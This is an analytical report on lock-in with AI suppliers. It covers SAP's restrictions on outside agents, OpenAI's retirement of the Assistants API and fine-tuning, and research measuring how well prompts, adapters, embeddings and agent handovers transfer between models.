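SAP defends this arrangement by saying that its own agents know the business logic and so make fewer pointless calls. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, said in the webinar that an agent without enough context often resorts to trial and error. According to SAP's sponsored article, finding an employee's manager and peers in its personnel software took 565,000 tokens (the units of text for which model suppliers charge) and cost $1.70 over a standard MCP connection, compared with 80,000 tokens and $0.24 over one that supplied more context.

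SAP chose this one query, and the result does not show that only SAP could supply the context. If the query were typical, the better connection would save Tarn $1.46 a query, or $1,460 a day at 1,000 queries. If SAP also permitted a standard connection, it could charge up to $1.46 a query for the better one before Tarn would prefer the standard one. If SAP permitted only its own route, it could charge more.

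By the summer, SAP was permitting other routes. Its MCP Gateway turns APIs that a customer already runs into tools that an outside agent can call. Tarn's staff would choose which tools to offer, and Copilot would do its own planning. SAP's software would issue the agent's credentials, limit its use and log its calls. SAP sells the gateway as part of the Enhanced and Premium editions of its Integration Suite, so a customer on a lower edition would have to upgrade. About 20 customers had tried it before its release began on the day of the webinar. ASUG also reports that SAP had recently begun to allow other suppliers' MCP servers. Tarn could use one of those instead of SAP's gateway, but it would have to handle authentication and security itself, at what Momm called "their own risk".

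These options made Forrester's claim that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule agents out of date. However, the preferred route, the Agent Gateway, was still unreleased at the end of June, two months after the policy that made it necessary. On 27 October, Bühlmann, in *DSAG fordert planbare Kosten für SAPs KI-Agenten*, described outside agents' access through a secured gateway as still to come. Three days later, Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, quoted SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, as saying that the whole platform was generally available and that the agent gateway ensured "full interoperability". A staged release could explain the difference.

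### What the endorsed routes cost

Forrester reported in May that Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building agents, and running the agents were both free until 31 December 2026, and that A2A traffic was free without a cap. SAP had not disclosed what it would charge in 2027 for these, for heavy use of the Agent Gateway, or for data leaving its Business Data Cloud, a separate product for analysis. In late October, the German-speaking user group DSAG was still asking what customers would pay after the free period. According to Bühlmann, only selected customers were offered free running of self-built agents.

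A company choosing between Joule and an outside agent in 2026 could therefore compare only introductory prices. These look like the bargain in Klemperer's pattern of a bargain followed by a rip-off, and Forrester expects the rip-off in 2027. SAP could still set moderate prices, particularly if customers can take their agents elsewhere. Forrester advises customers to cap later prices in any SAP contract they renew in 2026.

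Under a pricing model called Digital Access, SAP already charges some customers for certain documents that outside systems create in its software. E3 Magazine, which covers the SAP market, fears that these charges will escalate as agents read and write data in bulk. DSAG's *New SAP API Policy* (2026) says that SAP had spoken of a fair-use model for APIs, and asks SAP to set out the details in the policy.

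### The one interface SAP has blocked

By the end of June SAP had named only one interface, ODP-RFC, as not permitted. ODP stands for Operational Data Provisioning, SAP's method of supplying data in bulk and then sending only what has changed. RFC, or remote function call, is an older way for one program to run a procedure inside another. Together they let an outside tool copy a large table once and keep the copy up to date. Forrester's example is a manufacturer that uses Microsoft's SAP ODP connector to feed its finance data into Microsoft's analysis software. SAP says it built the interface for internal use and never meant others to extract data through it in bulk.

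On 9 June 2026 SAP shipped a security patch that blocks such calls. A customer first runs a self-assessment tool to see whether any outside program uses the interface. If none does, SAP wants the customer to install the patch immediately. A customer that depends on the interface is supposed to contact SAP, plan a replacement, move to it and then install the patch. In the meantime it can suspend the block until 31 December 2026, after which the restriction becomes permanent. SAP warns that the tool cannot prove that no forbidden calls exist, so a company might install the patch after a clean result and find that a nightly report has stopped.

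The cost of replacing ODP-RFC depends on which alternative a customer can use. Forrester named the Business Data Cloud for analysis and the MCP Gateway for agents, and objected that SAP meters both. ASUG later reported a potentially cheaper option, which is to get the same data through OData, a documented web interface that SAP had no plan to restrict. A company whose tools already support OData might only need to change a connector and test it.

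Momm expects SAP to flag more interfaces. That would hurt firms that sell SAP add-ons, many of which rely on undocumented interfaces. They may have to rewrite their products or drop features where no published API does the same job, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. Robert Holland, head of research at SAPinsider, told the publication that SAP was acting too late.

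### Objections and replies

DSAG accepted that SAP had legitimate concerns about security and stability, but thought the restrictions went further than the technology required. Much of its complaint was about contracts. SAP defines permitted use through a catalogue and product documents that it maintains itself, and DSAG said their contractual status was unclear. It asked SAP to protect existing integrations explicitly in the policy, allow more transition time, and make no unilateral or retroactive changes. It also did not know how SAP would apply the policy when customers renewed old contracts, which they had signed too early to negotiate an AI clause.

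Some evidence supports SAP's stability argument. Momm said that automated traffic had grown so sharply in some products that SAP had to slow down certain customers to protect others on the same system. That is a good reason to limit the number of calls, but a weaker reason to treat an agent's calls differently from the same number of calls by an ordinary program. The AI clause also makes no exception for companies that run SAP on their own servers, where an overload mainly harms the company that caused it.

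On security, SAP points out that attackers compromised software packages used with its products the same week it published the policy. It also cites a flaw that exposed up to 200,000 MCP servers. The danger is serious, because anyone who takes over an agent's connection can reach whatever the agent can, which in an ERP system may include payments. But SAP now lets customers accept this risk by running other suppliers' MCP servers, so a ban was not the only way to deal with it.

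SAP also denies that it is forcing anyone to use Joule. According to its slides, customers may use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture, and its article cites the two-way link between Joule and Microsoft 365 Copilot as a working example. Customers can still choose their assistant and general-purpose model, but under A2A they have much less choice about which agent does the work inside SAP.

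SAP also maintains that the policy only unifies existing controls. This is true of rate limits, which SAP had already documented for several products. But the article cites no earlier clause barring agents, and Gartner's *First Take* (2026) treated the AI restrictions as new and told companies to review their designs urgently. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) is more sympathetic, noting that the clause targets a particular kind of AI behaviour rather than AI in general.

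### Access to data and access to business logic

SAP's remaining argument concerns intellectual property. ERP Today reports that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told investors that "customer's data is customer's data" and that SAP would not charge for access to it, but would protect "the domain knowhow sitting in our ERP". According to the sponsored article, this distinction applies to agents because an ordinary integration tool reads a sales order and passes it on, while an agent that follows the order through delivery and billing to the ledger also learns how SAP has organised a business, a structure the company has refined over five decades.

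SAP has a commercial reason to worry about this, since a rival that understood the structure could more easily imitate or replace its software. But the boundary is hard to draw. An agent can't use a sales order without learning what the fields mean, and anyone who reads a published API's documentation learns some of the same things. Part of the business logic also belongs to the customer. Tarn, for example, wrote its own rule about disputed invoices, even if it stores the rule in SAP's format.

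A secure outside agent that made very few calls would satisfy SAP's concerns about stability and security, but not its concern about agents learning the business logic. If SAP still restricts such an agent, its reason is commercial, as critics of the policy suspect.

The rules most immediately affect which AI Tarn can use while it stays with SAP, much as with Slack. To leave SAP, Tarn would need to extract all its records, which it could do through an endorsed route, a permitted interface of its own or a legal right to export. It would also have to rebuild its business logic in the new system, which was already expensive before anyone used AI agents. Agents could reduce that cost by tracing how the old system handles each kind of order and writing down the rules, but the clause gives SAP some control over which agents can do this through its APIs.

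Forrester tells customers to resist the policy and negotiate hard, but also says "Do not migrate," which suggests that leaving SAP is already expensive. Yet Forrester thinks SAP's position is weaker than it looks. Microsoft had sold more than 20 million paid Copilot seats by its April 2026 earnings report, while most of SAP's 224 agents were not yet in full general release. A supplier that closes its system while its own product lags may push customers towards alternatives. SAP allowed outside MCP servers within about two months of the policy, which suggests that it did not feel free to ignore them.

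### Celonis's lawsuit and the European cases

The dispute over SAP data began before the agent rules. Celonis sells process-mining software, which analyses business records to find delays and waste. It sued SAP in federal court in San Francisco in March 2025. *Cracks in the Data Door*, by Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, explains Celonis's complaint that SAP, after buying its competitor Signavio in 2021, made it harder and more expensive for customers to use their SAP data with other process-mining tools.

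On 27 October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let most of Celonis's antitrust claims against SAP proceed, including the claim that SAP has monopolised a separate market for access to the data in its ERP systems. SAP replies that data access is a function of its software, not a separate product. If Celonis is right, SAP could have a monopoly even though it competes with other ERP suppliers, because a company already running SAP can buy access to that data only on SAP's terms. The judge treated the claim as a dispute over customers' access to their own data rather than over SAP's refusal to deal with a rival, which is generally harder to challenge under American law. He postponed a final decision on both points until the parties had produced evidence.

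In an expanded complaint proposed in May 2026, Celonis alleges that SAP has left only two technical routes for extracting data (Fulmer, 2026, *Celonis V. SAP Update*). One is OData, but Celonis says SAP has withdrawn support for it, a claim that conflicts with what SAP told customers in June about ODP over OData. The other is Datasphere, an SAP product whose fees Celonis says can exceed the price of the outside tool that needs the data. SAP denies the allegations.

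On 25 June the judge allowed Celonis to add trade-secret claims to its antitrust suit against SAP (Wilts, 2026, *Celonis can add trade-secret claims to antitrust suit against SAP*). Before this ruling, Fulmer gave the trial date as 7 December 2026. The court has yet to decide whether SAP broke the law. SAP also sued Celonis in June 2025 at Europe's Unified Patent Court over a patent on data access by an external cloud-based analysis system, according to Bloomberg Law's *SAP Sues Celonis in EU Patent Court, WirtschaftsWoche Says* (2025).

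Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided in July 2026 not to open an abuse case over allegations that SAP had obstructed access to data, according to Dow Jones' *Bundeskartellamt sieht von Missbrauchsverfahren gegen SAP ab* (2026). The decision is somewhat favorable to SAP, but it does not settle the American claims.

The binding commitments that the European Commission obtained from SAP that month cover maintenance and support for on-premises software, not the API policy, so they give outside agents no new access. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns*, customers can divide their SAP systems into parts, choose a different support provider or none for each part, and end licences in certain circumstances. SAP (2026) says that the commitments apply worldwide for ten years from 10 July 2026,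 and that it will waive its fee for customers who return to SAP support. A company can now try an independent support firm without paying that fee if it returns.

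## OpenAI's retirement of its Assistants API

OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build an AI assistant into a website or program while OpenAI's servers held most of the assistant's working parts. When OpenAI closed the API, every customer had to move, if only to another OpenAI product. Slack and SAP, by contrast, left records in place and limited what outside AI products could do with them. The closure of the API therefore showed what a hosted agent consists of and which parts a customer can get back.

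OpenAI released the Responses API to succeed the Assistants API in March 2025 and at first aimed to shut down the older API in the first half of 2026, according to its *Assistants API (v2) FAQ*. It gave formal notice on 26 August 2025, although the entry in its *Deprecations* is dated 20 August. OpenAI shut down the Assistants API as planned on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. In *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), OpenAI described assistants as an early approach to agents from before reasoning models and said the Responses API now had all the same features.

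### The parts of one support assistant

Suppose Tarn Freight had used the Assistants API to build an assistant that answered customers' questions about late pallets. The assistant would have had six parts, and OpenAI's documentation indicates what Tarn could do with each.

| Part | Could Tarn read it out? | Moving to the Responses API | Moving to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, until the shutdown | A button converted them | Copy the text and retest |
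| Tool definitions | Yes, until the shutdown | The same button converted them | Rewrite in the rival's format |
| Uploaded files | Text only | No work | Upload Tarn's own copies |
| Vector store (the search index) | Text, but no embeddings | No work | Build a new index |
| Conversation threads | Yes, until the shutdown | Tarn's own code had to copy them | Tarn's own code had to copy them |
| Logic for running tasks | No | Rewrite | Rewrite |

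An assistant's instructions could be up to 256,000 characters long. A "Create prompt" button in OpenAI's dashboard turned the instructions, model choice and tool list into a "prompt", a stored set of settings for the Responses API. Some customers could not find the button, including the one who started the forum thread *Migration Guide to Responses API is Wrong/Incomplete*. Customers could create prompts only in the dashboard, which was a problem for a developer in the announcement's discussion whose program created assistants automatically.

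An assistant could have up to 128 tools, according to OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive*. One of Tarn's tool definitions might describe a shipment lookup that requires a pallet number. The model only chose the tool and filled in the request. Tarn's own software ran the lookup, as the current version of OpenAI's *Assistants API (v2) FAQ* explains, so Tarn already had that code.

Uploaded files were harder to recover. Customers who tried to download them got the error "Not allowed to download files of purpose: assistants". A respondent in the forum thread *Not allowed to download files of purpose* explained that customers could download only files the assistant had generated. The company behind another thread, *Unable to retrieve Assistant file content*, kept its own copy of every upload with Amazon for this reason. A respondent in *File uploads error* suggested that the rule protects end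 users, since anyone with a company's API key could otherwise read their files.

Users can partly get round the rule if a file is in a vector store, because the call described in OpenAI's *Retrieve vector store file content* returns the file's text. But the search tool could not read images inside documents, so a customs guide recovered this way would have no diagrams.

By default, the search tool split each document into passages of 800 tokens that overlapped by 400, so a 10,000-token guide became 24 passages. The tool gave the model at most 20 passages, or 16,000 tokens, which helps explain why OpenAI recommended allowing at least 20,000 tokens of input. A rival's tool would probably split the guide and rank its passages differently, which is another reason to test a new index.

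### Copying the conversations

A thread held one conversation between a user and an assistant, and could contain up to 100,000 messages. OpenAI offered no migration tool for threads. An earlier version of its *Assistants migration guide* told customers to start new chats in the new format and copy old ones "as necessary", and included a short sample program to adapt.

The sample program needed the ID of each thread, so Tarn needed to have kept a list of them. The program was written to copy text and linked images, but not uploaded images or the notes showing which file an answer came from. A missing line also made it stop with an error, and another line discarded the linked images. OpenAI has since corrected both mistakes, but the program no longer works because the API call that read threads is gone.

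A customer that acted in time could copy its conversations quickly. The default limit was 1,000 read requests a minute, so Tarn could have fetched 200,000 short conversations, at one request each, in 200 minutes. The larger job was writing and testing the program that copied them and deciding where to store the copies.

The logic for running tasks was part of OpenAI's own software, so customers could not export it. When someone asked about a pallet, OpenAI's servers started a "run". They selected which earlier messages to send to the model, paused while Tarn's program looked up the shipment, and continued once they had the answer. If Tarn's program took longer than about ten minutes, the run expired. Under the Responses API, OpenAI expects the customer's program to trim long histories, handle tool calls and retry failed requests. A developer in *Assistants API → Responses API* called this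 an "architecture change", though a reply pointed out that OpenAI can still store the conversations.

### After the shutdown

One company's help bot stopped working on the day of the shutdown. A former employee had typed the bot's instructions into the dashboard years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), the company reports that every attempt to read the instructions returned a "not found" error, although the vector store was still readable. OpenAI's documentation chatbot had wrongly told the company that old assistants were still available.

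Two other customers in the discussion recovered their instructions from logs of past requests, which happened to include the full text. Another could not recover theirs, and complained that OpenAI's emails had mentioned deprecation and migration but never warned that content would be deleted. The older FAQ may have added to the misunderstanding, since it stated that OpenAI stored uploaded data "indefinitely until a user manually deletes it".

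These are a few forum posts, and they don't show how many customers lost something. OpenAI had given a year's notice, and a customer could have copied its instructions in minutes. Still, one customer sensibly suggested that OpenAI could have switched off the API a week before removing the content. That company's users complained within hours of the shutdown, so a week would have been enough time to save the data.

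Many businesses used the API through another supplier, which decided how much help they got when it was retired. Zapier, whose service links programs without code, converted workflows that used its main assistant step and left them switched off for review, according to its *Important update*. Customers had to rebuild workflows that used other assistant steps. OpenWidget, which supplies chat windows for websites, dropped its assistant integration. Its *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), last updated a week before the shutdown, told customers to export their chat histories from OpenAI and recommended OpenWidget's own AI agent as a replacement.

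### Upgrading compared with leaving

Customers who pressed "Create prompt" soon had to move again. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down prompts too, on 30 November. OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* advises customers to put the instructions in their own program code. A developer remarked in *Deprecation notice* that this leaves "nothing hosted left for them to deprecate later". It also makes the instructions easier to take to another supplier, but staff who can't program can no longer edit them in a dashboard.

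The same developer advised a colleague to estimate the work involved in moving to Google's Gemini before attempting it. The move would require a new software library, a different way of calling tools, and instructions adjusted to a different model, and the colleague would still have to store prompts in code. An intermediate option is to change hosts but keep the same family of models. Microsoft publishes a guide to moving assistants to its own agent service.

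Moving to a rival is therefore more work than upgrading, but a forced upgrade reduces the extra cost of leaving. As an invented example, suppose the upgrade would take Tarn 120 hours and a move to a rival 200 hours, at $100 an hour. Before OpenAI announces the shutdown, Tarn can stay without rebuilding anything, so leaving would cost $20,000 more than staying. After the announcement, staying costs $12,000, so leaving costs only $8,000 more. Whenever a supplier makes its customers rebuild, it weakens their lock-in, at least until they have finished rebuilding.

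### Fine-tuned models and their base models

A customer has even less control over a fine-tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a completed training job produces a model ID, which the customer's programs use to call the model on OpenAI's servers. A respondent in *Fine-Tuning Model new prompt to view* confirmed that customers cannot download the weights. In an older thread, *Who owns fine tuned models?*, one respondent thought OpenAI kept tuned models in-house to guarantee itself the business. Another pointed out that the tuned part cannot run without the base model, so OpenAI would have to hand over its main product to make an export usable.

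Tarn can train another model on its 8,000 freight quotes only if it kept its own copy of the file. OpenAI does not let customers download training files either, according to the table of download rules in *File uploads error*.

When OpenAI retires a base model, every tuned version of that model also stops working. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for example, were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI is also ending the tuning service. It barred new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it barred those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

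In *Deprecation notice*, a separate thread about model shutdowns, a user lists four remaining models that support tuning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each. OpenAI will shut down all four on 14 January 2027. If the list is complete, a model tuned at the last moment, on 6 January, will work for only eight days unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

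OpenAI announced that date on 14 October 2026, three months in advance. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, and it cited neither reason in the announcement. In May, a participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had reassured a customer that six months' notice was likely.

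OpenAI says it is ending the service because tuning has become less useful. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company argues that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". If that is true of freight quotes, Tarn can replace its tuned model with a current one and a page of instructions. Otherwise, it can turn to Google's Gemini or to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, both of which could still be tuned in May 2026, according to Sawers. Those models are also closed, so Tarn would still depend on another company's retirement dates.

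Once OpenAI closes the base model, Tarn loses its tuned model whether it stays with OpenAI or leaves, so the tuned model is no longer a reason to stay. It therefore no longer counts toward S in the earlier calculation.

### Tuning a model whose weights the customer keeps

Together AI tunes and runs open-weight models for customers. Its *Can I download the weights of my model?* gives a one-line command for downloading a tuned model, which Tarn could then move to another host or to its own machines.

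The file can be small, because a common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA can represent the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Tarn would also need to keep the base model's weights, since the addition works only with them.

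No supplier can then switch the model off, though a host may stop running it. Tarn would have to find another host or buy suitable hardware, and arrange its own testing and security. The model would stay as it was while newer ones improved, so Tarn might want to replace it after a year or two anyway, but it would choose the date.

### Training another model on the answers

Tarn's histories contain text that OpenAI's models wrote. OpenAI's business terms give the customer ownership of this output but forbid using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. This is meant to stop rivals from cheaply copying a model's abilities by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. The 2023 terms made exceptions for tuning models within OpenAI's own service and for building models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer did not distribute those models.

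This restricts an ordinary company less than it may seem. Tarn can read its old conversations, search them, and give them to a rival's assistant as reference material, because none of that trains a model. It can also reuse its own instructions and documents, and train any model on quotes that its staff wrote.

The difficult case would be Tarn training an open-weight model on thousands of quotes written by OpenAI's model. Tarn would not be selling AI, so it would not be competing with OpenAI in the everyday sense. But its new model would replace a service it used to buy from OpenAI, and a strict reading of "compete" might cover that. Tarn could ask OpenAI for written permission or train only on quotes its staff wrote. The second option could be expensive if the assistant has written most of the quotes for two years and nobody recorded which ones.

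OpenAI's tuning guide describes the permitted version of this technique, in which a customer collects good answers from a large OpenAI model and uses them to train a smaller one. Self-service customers will lose that option in January 2027, when the tuning service stops accepting jobs.

### Exports from ChatGPT's business plans

ChatGPT's business plans are a separate product from the API and have their own export rules. On most of these plans, employees need an administrator to export their chat histories. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a Compliance API for Enterprise customers that lets archiving software collect conversations and files automatically. OpenAI designed it for audits and legal records, so a company has to convert the data before using it in another assistant.

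Those exports show what employees asked an agent and what it answered, but they can't replace the agent's settings. To move a custom agent, Tarn needs the agent's instructions, its reference files and a description of each connected tool. Someone with permission to edit the agent may have to copy these out by hand.

OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, its visual tool for designing agents, to close on 30 November 2026 and offered customers two replacements. The Agents SDK, a library for programmers, makes the agent's design part of the customer's own code. ChatGPT Workspace Agents run inside ChatGPT, which suits a company without programmers but leaves the agent on OpenAI's servers, as the Assistants API did.

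## Experiments in moving prompts, tuned models and agents to another model

A customer that saved its assistant's instructions before OpenAI closed the Assistants API still had to find out whether another model would follow them equally well. Several research groups measured this in 2025 and 2026. They moved something fitted to one model, such as a prompt (the written instructions a model receives), a tuned model or an agent's half-finished work, to another model and compared the results. Most of them used benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with known answers. This makes the results precise, but they cover only part of what a company goes through when it switches models.

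### Prompts copied unchanged

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, took prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and copied them unchanged to two newer OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and to Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. The tasks were five sets of programming problems. They then adapted the prompts with a method of their own, which finds good prompts for the old and the new model on some practice tasks, has GPT-5 describe how the two sets differ, and has GPT-5 rewrite other prompts accordingly. Averaged over the five sets, the models solved these shares of the problems at the first attempt:

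| Model | Copied prompt | Adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with its own prompt | 45.1% | not applicable |
| o3 | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 42.6% |

On each new model, the copied prompt scored about 5.5 points lower than the adapted one. Even with the copied prompt, o3 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o had, so a company making that move would have missed part of the gain but still had better results than before. Moving to Llama lowered the score by 8 points with the copied prompt and by 2.5 with the adapted one, and the smaller drop is probably due to Llama being a weaker model, which a better prompt can't fix.

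Rewriting a prompt without testing it can give worse results than copying it. On a set of competition problems, o3 solved 48.6% with the copied prompt, 56.4% with the adapted one, and 31.9% with one rewritten by OpenAI's general-purpose prompt optimizer. Adapting the prompts made much less difference in a system of four cooperating agents. When all four moved to Llama, the system solved 87.6% of an easier set with copied prompts and 87.8% with adapted ones, perhaps because one agent debugs what the others write.

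Amazon has tested prompt transfer on its own work. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 128,000 labelled examples from a shopping catalogue, where the model reads a product's description and fills in details such as colour or screen size. Models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model fills in wrong details or misses right ones. For text-only prompts, automatic adaptation scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than copying the prompt on five models from Amazon and Anthropic. Experts adapting prompts by hand did about as well where the researchers compared them, though on one model the expert's prompt scored slightly below the copied one.

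The manual and automated methods differed far more in labour cost than in scores. Venkataraman and colleagues put manual adaptation at about 60 person-days per model and automated adaptation at two. At the $100 an hour used for Tarn Freight's engineers, that is $48,000 against $1,600. They give the same 60 days for all five models they list, which suggests they estimated the time rather than recorded it. The figure is also Amazon's, for a large catalogue, and a smaller company with a few prompts would need less time.

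Adaptation can also raise the running cost. On the two Claude models, the adapted prompt scored just over half a point higher than the copied one, but the cost per product rose from about 5 cents to 16 cents. That adds roughly $111,000 for a million products, so a company might sensibly keep the copied prompt and accept the slightly lower score.

According to Venkataraman and colleagues, the part of a prompt that defines the task, such as what counts as a colour, transfers reliably to another model. The instructions on output format and the conventions of a particular supplier most often need changing. A mistake in these may lower the score only slightly but prevent the next program in a workflow from reading the output at all.

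### Why some prompts move better than others

Other experiments have produced mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried prompts tuned for each of eleven models on the other ten, in a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than when the receiving model worked without the other model's prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for chess puzzles on one model raised another model's average score in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16.

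The most encouraging evidence comes from IBM's *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used software that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the best. They ran it on a cheap model, then used the winning prompt unchanged on stronger models, some from other suppliers. In 36 of 48 comparisons, that prompt did at least as well as one tuned directly on the stronger model.

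These findings are consistent with each other if a prompt's content determines how well it transfers. *Surrogate Fidelity* attributes its poor results to prompts that correct one model's particular mistakes, which other models don't make. Oved and colleagues suggest that because a weak model handles ambiguity poorly, the search has to spell out rules and exceptions that a stronger model can also use. They call this a hypothesis, but their prompts for weak models were indeed longer and had more direct commands. Differences in content would also explain why the 5.5 points in *PromptBridge* do not apply to every prompt.

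Cutting a prompt to the minimum one model needs can make it fail on another. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts shortened this way usually worked on the five other models tested, but one shortened for the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of them.

The computing needed to retune a prompt from scratch is cheap. In one of IBM's tests, a full search on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $28.52, and a search on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano cost $3.11. Haiku scored 56.0% with the prompt from its own search and 54.6% with the prompt from the GPT-4.1 nano search. Neither price includes the work of collecting examples with known answers, which the software needs to compare prompts.

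### Adapters for tuned models

A prompt is text that any model can process. A tuned model is harder to move, even when the customer holds the weights. LoRA, the common method described earlier, produces an adapter, a small set of numbers to add to the base model's weights. Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.5 and tuning changes it to 0.8 to improve freight quotes. The adapter stores the difference, +0.3. In another model, the weight in that position might be 0.9 and serve a different purpose, so adding 0.3 to it would be meaningless. The grids of weights also often differ in size, which makes the addition impossible.

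*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating the adapter instead. The method finds the main patterns in each base model's weights, calculates the best match between the two sets, and converts the adapter's changes accordingly. This takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics processor and needs no training examples. However, the method requires the weights of both base models, so it can't move an adapter into or out of a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

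They tested it on four small open models with four sets of multiple-choice questions. The paper states average gains over the untuned models of 0.85% for translated adapters and 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the new model, but the sixteen results it lists average about 0.7% and 1.3%, a wider gap. Direct training helped most with a Llama model on a test of everyday reasoning, raising accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the translated adapter reached only 56.7%. Where translation matched training, there was usually little to gain. So far, the method has helped least when a customer's tuned model is much better than the untuned one.

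The alternative is to train again from saved examples. If the examples are gone but the old tuned model still runs, the customer can use it to generate new ones. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, that does this. They say it works across model families but takes about as long as the original training, and the generated examples may not resemble the real ones. Tarn would avoid that problem if it kept its file of 8,000 freight quotes.

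Some products personalise a model with a "soft prompt", a string of numbers learned for each user and used in place of written instructions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues say in *Don't Start Over* that these prompts also stop working when the model changes. They propose converting the old prompts, which is cheaper than retraining every user's prompt. A company that wants to be able to switch models would do better to store each user's preferences in words.

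### Re-embedding an archive

Like adapters, embeddings fit only one model, so Tarn has to embed its questions and its archive with the same one. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the old model put passages about late deliveries near (0.9, 0.1) and passages about customs near (0.2, 0.8). If the new model put late deliveries near (0.2, 0.8), a new question about a late pallet would bring up customs forms from the old archive, with no error message. While Tarn converts its archive, it has to keep the old and new embeddings in separate indexes and embed each question with both models.

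The machine cost is small. Suppose Tarn has a million documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens. If the new index splits them into passages of 800 tokens that overlap by 400, as OpenAI's search tool did by default, the model reads nearly every token twice:

2,000,000,000 × 2 = 4,000,000,000 tokens

Oved and colleagues give the published price of GPT-4.1 nano as $0.10 per million input tokens. At the same price, running the whole archive through an embedding model would cost $400. Even at ten times that price, it would cost $4,000, about 2% of the $180,000 Tarn would pay to switch.

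Checking the new index could cost more than building it. If staff try 300 searches and spend ten minutes on each, at $50 an hour, that comes to $2,500.

### A second model takes over the work

With agents, a new model may also have to continue a task that another has begun. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied this at Amazon Web Services in 58,000 runs on 500 real software problems. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same supplier (Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol). One model started the repair and the other took over partway through. The second model received the edited files, either alone, with the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions, or with a summary of that record.

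| Share of problems solved | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Moving to the stronger model** | | |
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Takeover with full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Takeover with files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| **Moving to the cheaper model** | | |
| Cheaper model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Takeover with files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
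| Takeover with full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The same model scores differently in each half because each half counts only problems that were unfinished at the time of the switch.

A stronger model did better without the weaker model's record, perhaps because the record led it to repeat the weaker model's mistakes. With the Claude pair, letting Opus continue from Haiku's full record cost $1.61 per problem. Abandoning Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and solved more problems. A weaker model did better when it could see how the stronger one had reasoned. A company upgrading its agents might therefore let them restart unfinished jobs, while one moving to a cheaper model should hand over as much of the record as it can.

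In each of these pairs, both models came from the same supplier. *AgentBaton* (2026) tested handovers from stronger models to a more efficient one, including two whose reasoning is visible, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. For those two, placing the record directly in the new model's input usually worked better than supplying it as a log file. The pattern was different for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *AgentBaton* suggests this may be because OpenAI hides part of that model's reasoning. If so, a customer could export everything it can see and still leave behind reasoning that its next model would have used.

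Ordinary conversations may be easier to hand over to another model. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) switched models just before the last reply. In one test, the switch changed the score by between about -0.04 and +0.04, depending on which two models were paired and which came first.

### Notes, memories and unwritten habits

Agents often pass on their own notes instead of a full record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small games, whose rules the player has to work out, to measure what is lost when agents rely on such notes. It compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. All the agents in a chain used the same model, so any loss came from the handover.

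When each agent passed a note to the next, 19% to 48% of what an agent gained from experience was lost along the chain, depending on the model. A 300-character note could hold every rule, but each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and a single round, so clues that made sense only alongside later ones disappeared. New agents that received the complete record of earlier rounds instead did about as well as the agent that had played them all.

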